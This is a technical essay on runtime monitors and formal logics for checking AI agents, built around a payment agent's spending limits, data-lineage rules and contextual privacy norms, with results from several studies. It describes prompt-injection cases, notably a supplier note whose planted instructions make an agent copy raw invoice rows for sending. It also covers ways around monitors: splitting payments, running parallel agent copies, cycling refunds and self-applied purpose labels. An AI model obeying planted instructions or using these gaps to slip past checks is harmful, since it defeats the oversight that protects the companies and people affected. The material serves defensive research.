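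With two counters, such a machine can carry out any computation a computer can, but the learner has to treat every combination of counter values as a different situation. Bester and colleagues limit the length of an episode, which also limits how high a counter can go. If each of k counters can take Γ values, the number of situations is multiplied by Γ^k. For the hundred lifetime caps, this factor is again 10^470.

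The learning method, counterfactual Q-learning, reduces the experience needed. After each real step, it calculates what the reward and the next machine state would have been for every other machine state and counter value, and learns from all these cases. A robot that finds a C when its counter is at 3 therefore also learns what finding a C is worth when the counter is at 1 or 2.

Bester and colleagues tested the method on two tasks that no single reward machine can express for all sizes:

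- A robot had to observe A N times, then B, then C, then D N times. Over 40 trials, the counting automaton needed fewer samples than existing reward-machine methods. Much of the advantage came from reuse, since one counting automaton covers every N, while the other methods needed a separate machine and policy for each.
- An office robot had to collect a random number of letters, make one coffee for each recipient and deliver everything. The counting automaton had three working states and two counters however much mail there was, while the reward machine grew with the maximum amount of mail. The counting automaton also learned faster in every case.

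*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language whose rules can store values from events. For example, a rule can record how far a robot moved north and require it to move the same distance south. A monitor for such rules may have infinitely many states, so the usual guarantee that simple learning methods converge doesn't hold in general. The paper also leaves open which questions about these rules are decidable.

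In Donnelly and colleagues' main experiment, the robot observed a number N once and then had to observe B, C and N copies of D. Agents using the Runtime Monitoring Language learned the task for every N from 1 to 10, while counting automata failed for every N above 3. The automata could count, but the researchers had given them labels only for the numbers 1 to 3, a cutoff the researchers describe as arbitrary. Within that range, counting automata with counterfactual learning were the fastest of the methods tested.

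A second comparison concerned a task whose last step depends on whether the robot has observed A at least M times. The rule in the Runtime Monitoring Language stays the same size for every M. A counting automaton can also stay the same size under the definition that Bester and colleagues give, although Donnelly and colleagues conclude that it must grow in proportion to M because it can only test whether a counter is zero. The automaton can set its counter to M at the start and subtract 1 for every A until the counter reaches zero. The counter is then at zero exactly when the robot has observed A at least M times.

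A smaller result from Donnelly and colleagues may be the most useful for spending limits. They trained agents for 1,000 episodes with N fixed at 1. Agents that could observe the monitor's state learned to succeed consistently, while those trained with RMLGym, an earlier system that hides that state, did not learn the task reliably. A payment agent would likewise struggle to learn a spending limit if it couldn't see its running totals.

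### What to count

A monitor for R2 could be a short database query, but deciding which events the query should add up is harder than writing it. LTL's limited expressive power still matters for proofs about all possible runs, for learners that need a manageable number of states, and for open lists of payees.

Suppose the ledger for one supplier contains these entries for June:

- 1 June: the agent sends $20,000.
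- 8 June: the agent sends $15,000, but the transfer fails.
- 9 June: the agent sends the $15,000 again, and it arrives.
- 20 June: the supplier refunds $10,000.
- 28 June: the agent orders a transfer of $18,000, which the bank will carry out on 3 July.

The 30-day total on 30 June depends on what counts as a payment.

| What the monitor adds up | Total | Within $50,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Every transfer the agent ordered | $68,000 | No |
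| Orders that haven't failed | $53,000 | No |
| Orders that haven't failed, minus refunds | $43,000 | Yes |
| Money that has left the account | $35,000 | Yes |

Every row uses the same formula and arithmetic, and a company could defend any of these ways of counting. Counting every order is the most cautious, but it blocks legitimate payments after a few failed transfers. Subtracting refunds lets a supplier and a compromised agent make room for further payments by sending the same money back and forth. If the monitor counts only money that has left the account, the agent can order far more than $50,000 before the first transfer goes through.

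Even in a logic designed for sums, two payments can be counted as one. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) describes MonPoly, a monitor for MFOTL that represents the events at each time as relations, which are sets and so can't contain the same item twice. If the log records only payee and amount, two transfers of $30,000 to the same supplier with the same timestamp become one item, and the monitor counts $30,000 instead of $60,000. The formula for R2 includes the transfer's number to keep such transfers distinct.

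Splitting a payment is the simplest way around a limit on single events. Under the $5,000 limit in the ContrAgent example, an agent that can't send $8,000 at once can send $4,000 twice. R2 catches this because it adds up all payments to a supplier. A rule that requires a signature for any purchase above $5,000 misses it unless the monitor can identify which payments belong to the same purchase. Invoice numbers would help, but a supplier can also split an invoice.

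A limit also depends on when counting starts. If R2 used calendar months, the agent could send $50,000 on 30 June and another $50,000 on 1 July. A 30-day window prevents this, but only if the total persists when the agent restarts.

Starting points are easy to get wrong even in a formal logic. Decker and Pirogov give this example, in which e1 and e2 are events counted between two resets:

G(¬reset U[2e1 − e2 > −10] reset)

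They explain it as allowing at most twice as many e1 as e2, with a margin of 10, but the formula limits e2 to about twice e1. The G at the front also makes the formula apply from every step, so the count restarts at each one. Suppose a reset is followed by ten e1 events, then twelve e2 events, then another reset. Over the whole period, 2e1 − e2 is 8, well within the limit. But counting from the first e2 event gives −12, so the formula rejects the run.

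Ho and Madnani found a similar mistake in a published shortcut for counting events in a later interval. In one of their counterexamples, both events happen between times 1 and 2, but the shortcut counts them as happening between times 2 and 3.

### Whose payments to add up

R2 applies to "one payee", so the monitor has to determine which ledger entries refer to the same payee. Suppose one owner has three companies that invoice separately, and the agent pays each of them $45,000 in June. If the monitor groups payments by company name, it finds three totals below the limit, although the owner has received $135,000. The same thing happens if one company appears under three spellings of its name.

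Grouping by bank account has the opposite problem when many small suppliers use the same payment service. The monitor adds up payments to unrelated businesses and requires second signatures for ordinary invoices. A table of each supplier's owners could solve both problems, and an MFOTL formula could refer to it. But somebody has to keep the table up to date, and dishonest suppliers have a reason to hide their owners.

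The rule also doesn't specify whose spending it limits. If the company runs five copies of the payment agent and each has its own monitor, each copy could send the same supplier $40,000. The supplier would receive $200,000 without an alarm, even if every monitor worked perfectly. Payments by human staff should probably count too if the aim is to limit the company's losses to one fraudulent supplier.

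A shared ledger is necessary but may not be enough. Suppose two copies check the total at the same moment, and both find that the supplier has received nothing this month. Each then sends $30,000, which is within the limit on its own, but together they exceed it by $10,000. To prevent this, each copy has to reserve the amount in the ledger before it pays, and the ledger has to handle reservations one at a time. If a payment fails, somebody has to release its reservation, or failed payments will gradually use up the limit. But if the payment went through despite an error message, releasing the reservation lets the copies overspend.

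The company could instead give each of the five copies its own limit of $10,000 per supplier. The copies then don't need to communicate, and together they can't exceed $50,000. But a copy with an invoice for $15,000 would need a second signature even if the other four had paid that supplier nothing.

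## Rules about where data came from

Just as R2 can forbid a payment because of earlier payments, a rule can forbid sending a file because of what went into it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A note from a supplier contains planted instructions. The agent follows them, copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, and then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor.

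Hossain and colleagues use the term cumulative authorization failure for a permitted action that completes a workflow the user has forbidden. For example, when an agent emails a file to an auditor, a check on that call alone finds nothing wrong if the agent may use the mail tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. A transfer to a prohibited recipient is a local violation, because it is visible in the call's own arguments.

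Small disclosures can also add up to a forbidden one. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-30B a calendar task with a limit on total disclosure. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every action passed its own check. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, 20 of 60 runs still exceeded the limit. With a guard that tracked total disclosure, no runs exceeded it and no harmless runs were blocked.

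### Lineage and three verdicts

For the invoice case, the monitor has to know what report.csv contains. Hossain and colleagues give each file z a lineage L(z), the set of sources it may have come from. When the agent writes a file z′ from inputs z₁, …, z_k, the monitor applies the rule

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(z_k)

A new file inherits at least the sources of all its inputs, even if the agent used only a word from one of those inputs. The monitor gets this information from recorded tool calls, never from the agent's account of what it did.

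Before each consequential action, the monitor returns one of three verdicts:

- Unknown, if the lineage needed to judge the action is incomplete.
- Violation, if the action's combined effect breaks the user's policy.
- Allowed, otherwise.

A monitor can't apply the user's rule by checking only whether a file came from the raw rows, because the totals came from them too. Such a check would stop the agent from sending the auditor anything useful. Hossain and colleagues therefore have the monitor check how the agent derived the outgoing file, so that it can treat adding up rows differently from copying them. Somebody still has to decide which operations make data safe to send, and adding up rows doesn't always do so, because a total over a single invoice reveals that invoice's amount.

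### What the monitor caught

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor at 120 points where the next action would break the policy. It raised an alarm at 107 of them (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" at six. At 120 matching harmless points, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. A gate that blocks both alarms and unknowns would therefore stop 94% of the violating actions and 6% of the harmless ones. The monitor found 95% of local violations but only 86% of cumulative ones.

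They also used the monitor as a gate on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. With Llama, the share of malicious runs that ended in an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, while completed harmless runs fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. Results for Qwen were similar. The next table shows the results for Llama with parts of the monitor removed.

| Monitor | Cumulative violations detected, of 80 | Malicious runs with unsafe effects, of 120 |
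|---|---|---|
| None | | 52 |
| Complete | 69 | 6 |
| Without links between files | 48 | 18 |
| Without the user's policy | 30 | 27 |
| Without memory of earlier steps | 16 | 31 |
| Complete, but with part of the log missing | 51 | 8 |

When part of the log was missing, the gate still prevented most unsafe effects because it blocked unknown cases, but only 76.7% of harmless runs finished. All the tests were scripted variations of 24 templates, so the 120 violating points are much weaker evidence than 120 different attacks would be.

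### Asking a person to approve

Many agents ask a person before taking a risky step, and the person may not know what is in the file either. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers approve or refuse agents' requests, half of which broke the user's policy. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
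| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's policy and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen stated in one place that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the study doesn't establish that this arrangement helps more than the log. The benefit of showing people the history at all looks larger. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, both screens led to 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

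Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they knew they were there to look for problems. Reviewers who see one bad request a month would probably do worse.

### Why these rules need variables

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives an example of a rule that needs no variables: a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. LTL can express this rule, but the rule would stop the agent from mailing the totals, since the agent must read the invoices to compute them. The formula can't connect the file the agent read with the file it sends. Separate propositions for each file don't help, because the agent creates files as it works.

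MFOTL's variables can stand for files as well as payees. Let copied(g, f) mean that the agent copied content from file g into file f, and let raw(g) mean that g holds raw invoice rows. The auditor rule is then

G ∀f ∀g ∀r ((send(f, r) ∧ outsider(r) ∧ P copied(g, f)) → ¬raw(g))

The agent may not send a file f to an outsider r if it copied content into f from any file that holds raw rows. MonPoly, the MFOTL monitor, checks a rule like this by searching for values that break it. Basin and colleagues explain that it then outputs those values, so the alarm would list report.csv, the invoice file and the auditor. They also report splitting Google logs with more than 26 billion events into slices and using MonPoly to monitor each slice separately.

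The formula covers only one copying step. If the agent copies the rows into scratch.csv and then copies scratch.csv into report.csv, the formula misses the violation unless scratch.csv itself counts as raw. A longer formula can cover any fixed number of steps, but no single formula of this kind covers chains of every length. Suppose the agent starts with a raw file 0 and a harmless file 1, then makes each new file n by copying file n − 2. File n then holds raw rows exactly when n is even. A formula that covered every chain could therefore distinguish even n from odd, which MFOTL can't do without arithmetic, for the same reason that LTL can't express "every second payment".

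The practical answer is to let a program outside the formula compute each file's lineage and add it to the log. The rule then becomes short:

G ∀f ∀r ((send(f, r) ∧ outsider(r)) → ¬lineage(f, raw_rows))

As with R2's running total, the verdict then depends on that program.

### Replaying recorded runs through MonPoly

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested MFOTL rules on recorded runs from existing benchmarks. They began with five general rules, each requiring earlier approval for one class of action: destroying data, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

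In AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, at least one rule fired in 70.1% of successful attacks, and the benign firing rate was 29.3%. In about half of the successful attacks, an alarm came before the final harmful call. On STAC, a set of 483 attacks built from calls that each look harmless, the rules flagged the harmful last step in 71.8% of cases.

These figures provide little evidence about temporal logic, because the AgentDojo runs contain no approvals. The rule "no transfer without an earlier approval" therefore fired on every transfer, and a list of risky tool names would have worked equally well. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work is mostly moving money, the five rules fired in 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

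On R-Judge, the general rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Kekatos and colleagues explain that most of the unsafe records are harmful because of their content, and expect any checker based on the structure of calls to do equally badly. But ContrAgent's contracts found most of the unsafe records in the same benchmark, so the poor result is probably due more to the five general rules than to the method.

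A rule about the payee's history uses what MFOTL adds. Kekatos and colleagues compare two banking runs that make the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. In the honest run, the money goes to a supplier that appears among the past transactions. In the attack, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. The rule that separates them is

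G ∀p (transfer(p) → P known_payee(p))

where known_payee(p) means that p appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. They tested a similar rule for email addresses in AgentDojo's office tasks.

| Rule | Tasks | Successful attacks detected | Benign firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer without approval | Banking | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| No transfer to a payee without a history | Banking | 70.0% | 24.0% |
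| No sending out without approval | Office | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| No email to an address without a history | Office | 39.2% | 10.9% |

If the monitor had silenced the same share of banking alarms at random, detection would have fallen to about 43%, so the payee's history is informative. The rates for harmless banking runs come from only 25 runs, but the pattern held across models. In 700 harmless banking runs, the history rule removed 75 alarms and added none. Kekatos and colleagues report this as highly significant, but the history rule fires only where the general rule also fires, so it could never have added an alarm. The useful result is the size of the reduction, about 11 percentage points.

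This rule checks whether the company has paid a supplier before, which doesn't show that the supplier is approved. It raises an alarm on the first invoice from every new supplier, but not on an invoice from a supplier that the company has paid before and no longer trusts.

### Errors in classifying tools

To decide which class a tool belongs to, Kekatos and colleagues searched its name for words such as "delete" or "transfer". This matched their own labels for 47 of 54 tools. One of the words for approvals, "ack" (short for "acknowledge"), also occurs in "Slack", so the monitor counted every call to invite_user_to_slack or remove_user_from_slack as an approval. One such call hid every later violation in the run, as a false "approved" label does in R1. After they fixed the mistake, detection in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

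Repeating the AgentDojo test with the hand-made labels raised detection to 79.9%, but it also raised the share of harmless runs in which the general rules fired from 29.3% to 43.9%. The earlier rate was lower partly because the word search had failed to recognise some risky tools.

### What the logs leave out

Kekatos and colleagues found explicit approvals in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs they examined, 6 of the 483 STAC attacks and 2 of the 571 R-Judge records. None of the three benchmarks includes real timestamps, so a rule such as "the customer must have consented within the last 24 hours" can't be tested on them. Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to show that MonPoly allows an export 12 hours after consent and flags the same export after 48 hours.

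In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything, so better logging would not have captured any approvals. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark with longer conversations, users gave permission before the agent changed any data in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs. But they gave it in ordinary sentences, which a monitor would have to interpret, and τ-bench has no labelled attacks for measuring detection.

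Kekatos and colleagues propose that every logged event should have twelve fields. Here is how they would serve the payment agent.

| Fields | What the payment agent's monitor could do with them |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Apply R2's 30-day window |
| Actor, tool, action | Recognise payments, and tell copies of the agent apart |
| Object, recipient | Connect a payment to its invoice and payee |
| Source | Follow customer data for R3 |
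| Approval number | Match an approval to one payment |
| Session number | Keep track of restarts |
| State before, state after | Check whether the money moved |
| Trust domain | Distinguish the company's own systems from outside sources |

These fields would help with all three of the company's rules, though some facts that decide whether an action is forbidden may never appear in any log. People can also falsify the record, so its entries are not conclusive evidence.

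### Rules that compare runs

Read strictly, R3 forbids customer records from influencing what outsiders receive. Checking this requires comparing runs with different records, so even a perfect log of one run isn't enough to tell whether the agent complied.

Clarkson and Schneider distinguish trace properties from hyperproperties. A trace property is a set of traces, and a system satisfies it if every one of the system's traces belongs to the set, so each trace can be checked on its own. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's whole set of traces is one of those sets. For example, a trace property can require the average response time in each run to be less than a second. Requiring the average over all runs to be less than a second is a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on the others.

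Pandey and colleagues illustrate influence with an assistant that arranges a meeting. It may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers the slot at 10. In another, the busy slot holds a confidential job interview, everything else is the same, and the assistant offers 11. Both slots are free in both runs, so neither offer is wrong by itself, but comparing the runs shows that the offer depends on the secret reason.

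Their rule applies to every pair of runs t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low(t) is the purpose and other inputs that aren't secret, hi(t) is the sensitive data, and D selects the part of that data the agent may use. The term obs(t) is what the agent discloses, and α keeps the parts of it that matter to the policy. For the auditor, D would return the totals, so two sets of invoices with the same totals must lead to the same message.

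Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which reads one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't catch any violation of this rule. A system with only one possible run satisfies the rule, because that run can only be compared with itself. An alarm on any run would therefore be false for the system that has only that run, so the monitor can never raise one. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it means that a more capable monitor wouldn't help unless it compared runs or was allowed to raise false alarms.

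Nine language models were also tested on the calendar example. When the models judged one step at a time, eight never blocked the leak in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked it three times. All nine blocked an obvious violation every time. When the models saw both runs side by side, eight caught the leak in all 30 trials and Llama-4-Maverick caught it in 17.

HyperLTL is a version of LTL for such rules, with variables that stand for whole traces. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) uses it to express noninterference, the classic requirement that secret inputs leave public outputs unchanged. R3 would look roughly like this:

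∀π ∀π′ (G same_other_inputs(π, π′) → G same_messages_out(π, π′))

The rule requires that, for any two runs π and π′, if all inputs except the customer records are the same throughout, outsiders receive the same messages throughout. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) describes the usual way to check such a rule, which is to run two copies of the system side by side and apply ordinary LTL to the combined run. The company could run a second copy of the payment agent on invented customer records and compare the two copies' outgoing mail. The second copy would need simulated tools to avoid making duplicate payments to suppliers.

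Comparing runs is harder when the agent's behaviour is partly random, as it usually is with language models. An assistant that picks between 10 and 11 by tossing a coin leaks nothing, but two of its runs will differ half the time. A weaker test requires only that the set of possible messages be the same whatever the records contain. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that passes this test. It outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, chosen arbitrarily. If the three options are equally likely, the output matches the secret two times in three, so the program still leaks information. If someone restricts the program to its third option, it always outputs the secret and fails the test. Removing possible runs can therefore make an agent break a rule of this kind, although it can never make an agent break R1.

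A better requirement is that each message be equally likely whatever the secret is. Pandey and colleagues show that no finite number of runs can determine with certainty, for every possible agent, whether it meets this requirement. In their own test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, they found no leak in 80 scheduling runs, which puts the rate of leaks below 3.7% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis had mistakenly reported a leak because the program comparing the answers counted an incidental difference in wording, even though the offered slots were identical.

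### What lineage tracking blocks and what it misses

Since comparing runs takes a lot of computation, most systems replace R3 with a rule about one run: no message whose lineage includes customer records may go to an outsider. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, FIDES. FIDES labels each piece of data, for example with the set of people who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text made from both.

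Nobody can yet trace precisely which parts of its input a language model used. FIDES therefore labels the model's output with the labels of everything in its input. This would catch the slow leak through a spreadsheet and notes, provided that the saved files keep their labels from month to month. But it also puts the records' label on text that uses nothing from them.

| What the agent does | Do the records influence what outsiders receive? | Verdict from lineage |
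|---|---|---|
| Summarises customer records in a message to a supplier | Yes | Violation |
| Reads customer records, then asks a supplier for a missing invoice, as it would have done anyway | No | Violation |
| Sends one of two standard letters, chosen because of a customer record | Yes | Allowed, if the letters themselves carry no label |
| Writes to a supplier before it reads any records | No | Allowed |

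The second row describes the common case, and it can stop an agent from completing most of its tasks. Costa and colleagues measured this effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attacks. Their labels mainly marked untrusted data, but these labels spread the same way as labels for secrets. Simple tracking cut the share of completed tasks from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack. It made little difference in travel, where the policies allowed most tools to use untrusted data.

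*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the term "label explosion" for the extreme form of this, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. An agent that works for a year and keeps notes would probably reach that point early unless somebody decides when to remove labels. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that agents may become unusable without safe rules for removing them.

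FIDES slows the spread by hiding labelled data from the model. The model receives a name such as "email 1" in place of the text and can pass that name to a tool without reading the contents. If it needs information from the contents, a second model without tools can read them and return an answer in a fixed form. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so the owners may decide to let the agent act on it. The version that Costa and colleagues tested did not restrict answers in this way. With the same checks, it completed 52.5% of banking tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks, more than simple tracking did but far fewer than an agent with no checks.

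The third row shows a leak that label tracking misses. Both letters are public, but a supplier who knows how the agent chooses can infer something about the customer from which one arrives. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES stops secret data from flowing directly into a message but doesn't stop leaks through the agent's decisions. Preventing those leaks would in effect mean forbidding all outside communication once the agent has read anything secret, much like Clarkson and Schneider's rule about files and the network.

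Pandey and colleagues point out that a company can prevent the influence instead of trying to detect it, by generating each outgoing message only from data that the purpose allows. For R3, one agent could handle customer records while another, with no access to them, writes to suppliers. This requires an extra run, and the second agent can't use a customer's details even when they would help. The separation works only if the first agent can't direct what the second writes or when.

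## When context decides whether an outcome is forbidden

Keeping customer records away from the agent that writes to suppliers is a crude way to enforce R3, because some outsiders have a right to some records. For example, a customer's accountant may be entitled to the customer's invoices. Whether a message breaks the rule therefore depends on circumstances that are often missing from a log of tool calls.

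In each row of this table, the log contains the same entry whether or not the agent broke a rule.

| Logged event | The agent complied if | The agent broke a rule if | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic's agent sends a patient's medication list to her doctor | The doctor needs it to treat her | The doctor wants it for a marketing study | Purpose |
| The agent sends the list to her employer | She agreed to this by phone | She never agreed | Consent |
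| The agent sends the list to Dr Lee | Dr Lee is treating her | Dr Lee stopped treating her last year | The recipient's role |
| An agent breaks into a server | Engineers built the server for a security exercise | The server belongs to another company | Real or test |
| A folder of customer files becomes public | A colleague changed the settings | The agent changed the settings | Who brought it about |

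None of these prohibitions is posable over the log, so no formula over the log can express them.

### The argument that context is only more propositions

One reply is that the log simply needs more entries. If the clinic records roles, purposes and consent, its rule becomes an ordinary formula:

G(send_list → ((doctor ∧ treatment) ∨ P consent))

The agent may send the list only to the patient's doctor for treatment, or if the patient has already consented. For this approach to work in general, three things have to be true:

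- Somebody can list every circumstance that affects the verdict.
- The monitor can detect those circumstances.
- Somebody can rank the rules when they conflict.

If all three premises are true, temporal logic can handle everything that context adds. The argument is valid, so its relevance to a real agent depends on how often the premises are true for that agent.

### Contextual integrity

Privacy rules best support the argument. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of personal information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its social setting. Privacy in Context's *Interactive Glossary* describes such a flow with five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the conditions on passing it along, such as confidentiality.

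Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, translated parts of the theory into temporal logic. Their norms can refer to earlier events, such as consent, and to later duties, such as notifying the patient. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, explain how the norms fit together. A positive norm permits a message if some condition holds. A negative norm permits it only if some condition holds. Whenever p₁ sends message m to p₂, at least one positive norm and all the negative norms must be satisfied:

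send(p₁, p₂, m) → (φ₁⁺ ∨ φ₂⁺ ∨ …) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ φ₂⁻ ∧ …)

Suppose a clinic may send a patient's records to her doctor, and may send them to anyone if she consents. These two rules are positive norms. Under an added negative norm, the clinic may send therapy notes only if she consents.

| Message | Is a positive norm satisfied? | Is the negative norm satisfied? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication list to her doctor, without consent | Yes | Yes, because it doesn't apply | Allowed |
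| Therapy notes to her doctor, without consent | Yes | No | Forbidden |
| Therapy notes to her doctor, with consent | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Medication list to a newspaper, without consent | No | Yes, because it doesn't apply | Forbidden |

The agent will be too cautious if the clinic forgets to write a positive norm, and it may send something it shouldn't if the clinic forgets a negative one.

DeYoung and colleagues used this approach on two US privacy laws, GLBA for finance and HIPAA for healthcare. The original logic represented the order of events but not clock time or the purpose of a message, so they had to add both. They also needed a way for a rule to refer to itself, because whether one disclosure is lawful under GLBA can depend on whether another would be. For example, an outside company that receives customer data from a bank may generally pass it to another outsider only if the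 bank could lawfully have sent it there directly.

### Listing the circumstances

DeYoung and colleagues wrote formulas for two sections of GLBA and seven of HIPAA, which is considerable evidence that people can list the relevant circumstances when a law spells them out. They left out the other sections because those don't regulate specific operations. One requires government agencies to establish "appropriate standards" for protecting customer records, but no list of events determines which standards are appropriate.

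The payment agent's owners have written one sentence per rule, so they have listed far fewer circumstances than a legislature would. Suppose a pipe bursts on a Sunday and the only available plumber isn't an approved supplier. R1 forbids the payment, but the owners would probably want the agent to make it. They could add an exception for emergencies, which would also cover fires, break-ins and many events nobody has thought of. Such a broad exception would keep the list of circumstances short, but an emergency is harder for the monitor to detect than a specific event such as a burst pipe.

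Contextual integrity does not automatically settle situations that nobody foresaw. According to the glossary from *Privacy in Context*, an information flow with no applicable norm needs further evaluation. *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (CPS-VO, 2023), a progress note on research by Nissenbaum and the computer scientist Michael Tschantz, reports progress on enforcing norms and a need for more work on how contexts form and what determines their purposes.

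### Predicates left to human judgment

Even a complete list of circumstances is useful only if somebody can determine which of them hold. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) divides predicates into objective ones, which a program can check, and subjective ones, which need a person. For example, HIPAA lets a hospital give a patient's information to the police if the hospital believes the patient's death was suspicious. A program can check whether the hospital sent the information, but generally not whether the hospital held that belief.

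Their algorithm treats each basic statement as true, false or unknown. It settles as much of the rule as it can from the log and returns the rest for a person to decide. When the log grows, the algorithm runs again on the undecided part.

One of their example rules matches the clinic's formula. Suppose a message about a patient's medications has the purpose "blood test", and the log is complete except that nobody has decided whether a blood test counts as treatment.

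| Is the recipient her doctor? | Has she consented? | What the algorithm returns |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compliant |
| No | Yes | Compliant |
| No | No | Violation |
| Yes | No | "Is a blood test a kind of treatment?" |

Garg and colleagues prove that any later version of the log satisfies the original rule exactly when it satisfies the part that remains after this procedure.

They estimate that a program could settle every statement in 17 of HIPAA's 84 clauses about sending information, and at least 80% of the statements in another 24. In the other 43 clauses, people would have to judge a larger share of the statements. These figures don't measure how many messages a person would have to review, since one subjective statement could affect every message or almost none.

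"Objective" also doesn't mean correct, because the sender in this system labels each message with its purpose and contents, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the content labels may be wrong. If an agent writes its own labels, it can label almost any message as treatment. A purpose label is more trustworthy if it comes from an earlier record that the agent can't edit, such as a doctor's order for the test.

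People can also agree on what happened but disagree about what to call it. *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (CPS-VO, 2019), an earlier note on the project by Tschantz and Nissenbaum, describes a model with a separate layer of interpreted predicates between the norms and the system's state. With this layer, two auditors can apply the same norm to the same events and record where their interpretations differ.

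It can be especially hard to determine who brought about an outcome. A log can record who made a folder public, but suppose the agent asked a colleague to do it. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses a logic that can express what an agent "sees to". Roughly, an agent sees to an outcome if its choice ensures it whatever others do. By that definition, the agent didn't see to the folder becoming public, because the colleague could have refused.

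The paper also uses probabilities, as in a duty to see to it that the agent reaches a checkpoint with probability at least 0.7. This threshold would be far too high for a prohibition on leaks, since it would permit an action with a 60% chance of causing one. A lower threshold would cover the request to the colleague, but the monitor would have to estimate how likely the colleague was to agree, and the log of a single run doesn't contain that probability.

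### Facts that the agent doesn't have

Some facts are easy to check but aren't available to the agent making the decision. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the files, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only HR and management may read, but nothing the assistant can see indicates this.

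Wu and Gong built PhantomPolicy, a benchmark of such cases. It has 60 risky cases and 60 safe ones that use the same kinds of action with permitted files or recipients. All involve office email and file sharing. The tools return ordinary business data without labels for who may read a file or whether a contact still works with the company.

Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. The high rate is unsurprising, since the models had neither the rules nor the facts. They were also instructed to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions, which Wu and Gong say probably led to more violations.

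When Wu and Gong added general rules to the instructions but withheld the facts about individual files and people, violations fell from 95.3% of risky cases to 40.7%. The rate ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. The models may have used clues in the requests or become more reluctant to share anything. The results for safe cases don't distinguish between these explanations, because they count violations rather than refusals.

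Wu and Gong then tested Sentinel, a checker that stores the missing facts in a world model, which is a graph of people, documents, projects and groups. Before an outgoing action, Sentinel applies the action to a temporary copy of the graph and checks seven rules. One rule requires the recipient to be active, and another prevents a file marked for HR from reaching anyone outside HR. Sentinel then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification.

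The baseline was a simple content filter that looks for sums of money and words such as "salary". Both methods classified completed runs from the five models, and human reviewers had already labelled those runs.

| | Accuracy | Violations detected, of 304 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 68.8% | 122 | 5 |
| Sentinel | 93.0% | 267 | 5 |

Sentinel's advantage therefore came entirely from detecting 145 more violations. Wu and Gong say the filter doesn't represent commercial products, some of which also use information about files and users.

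The 93.0% depends on a world model built to contain every relevant fact. Wu and Gong tested the effect of missing facts by removing people and documents at random. Sentinel detected 100% of violations with the complete world model, an average of 86.8% with 90% of the people and documents left, and 51.6% with half left. It raised no false alarms at any level. The decline is more informative than the exact figures, because Sentinel detected 88% with a complete world model in the main experiment.

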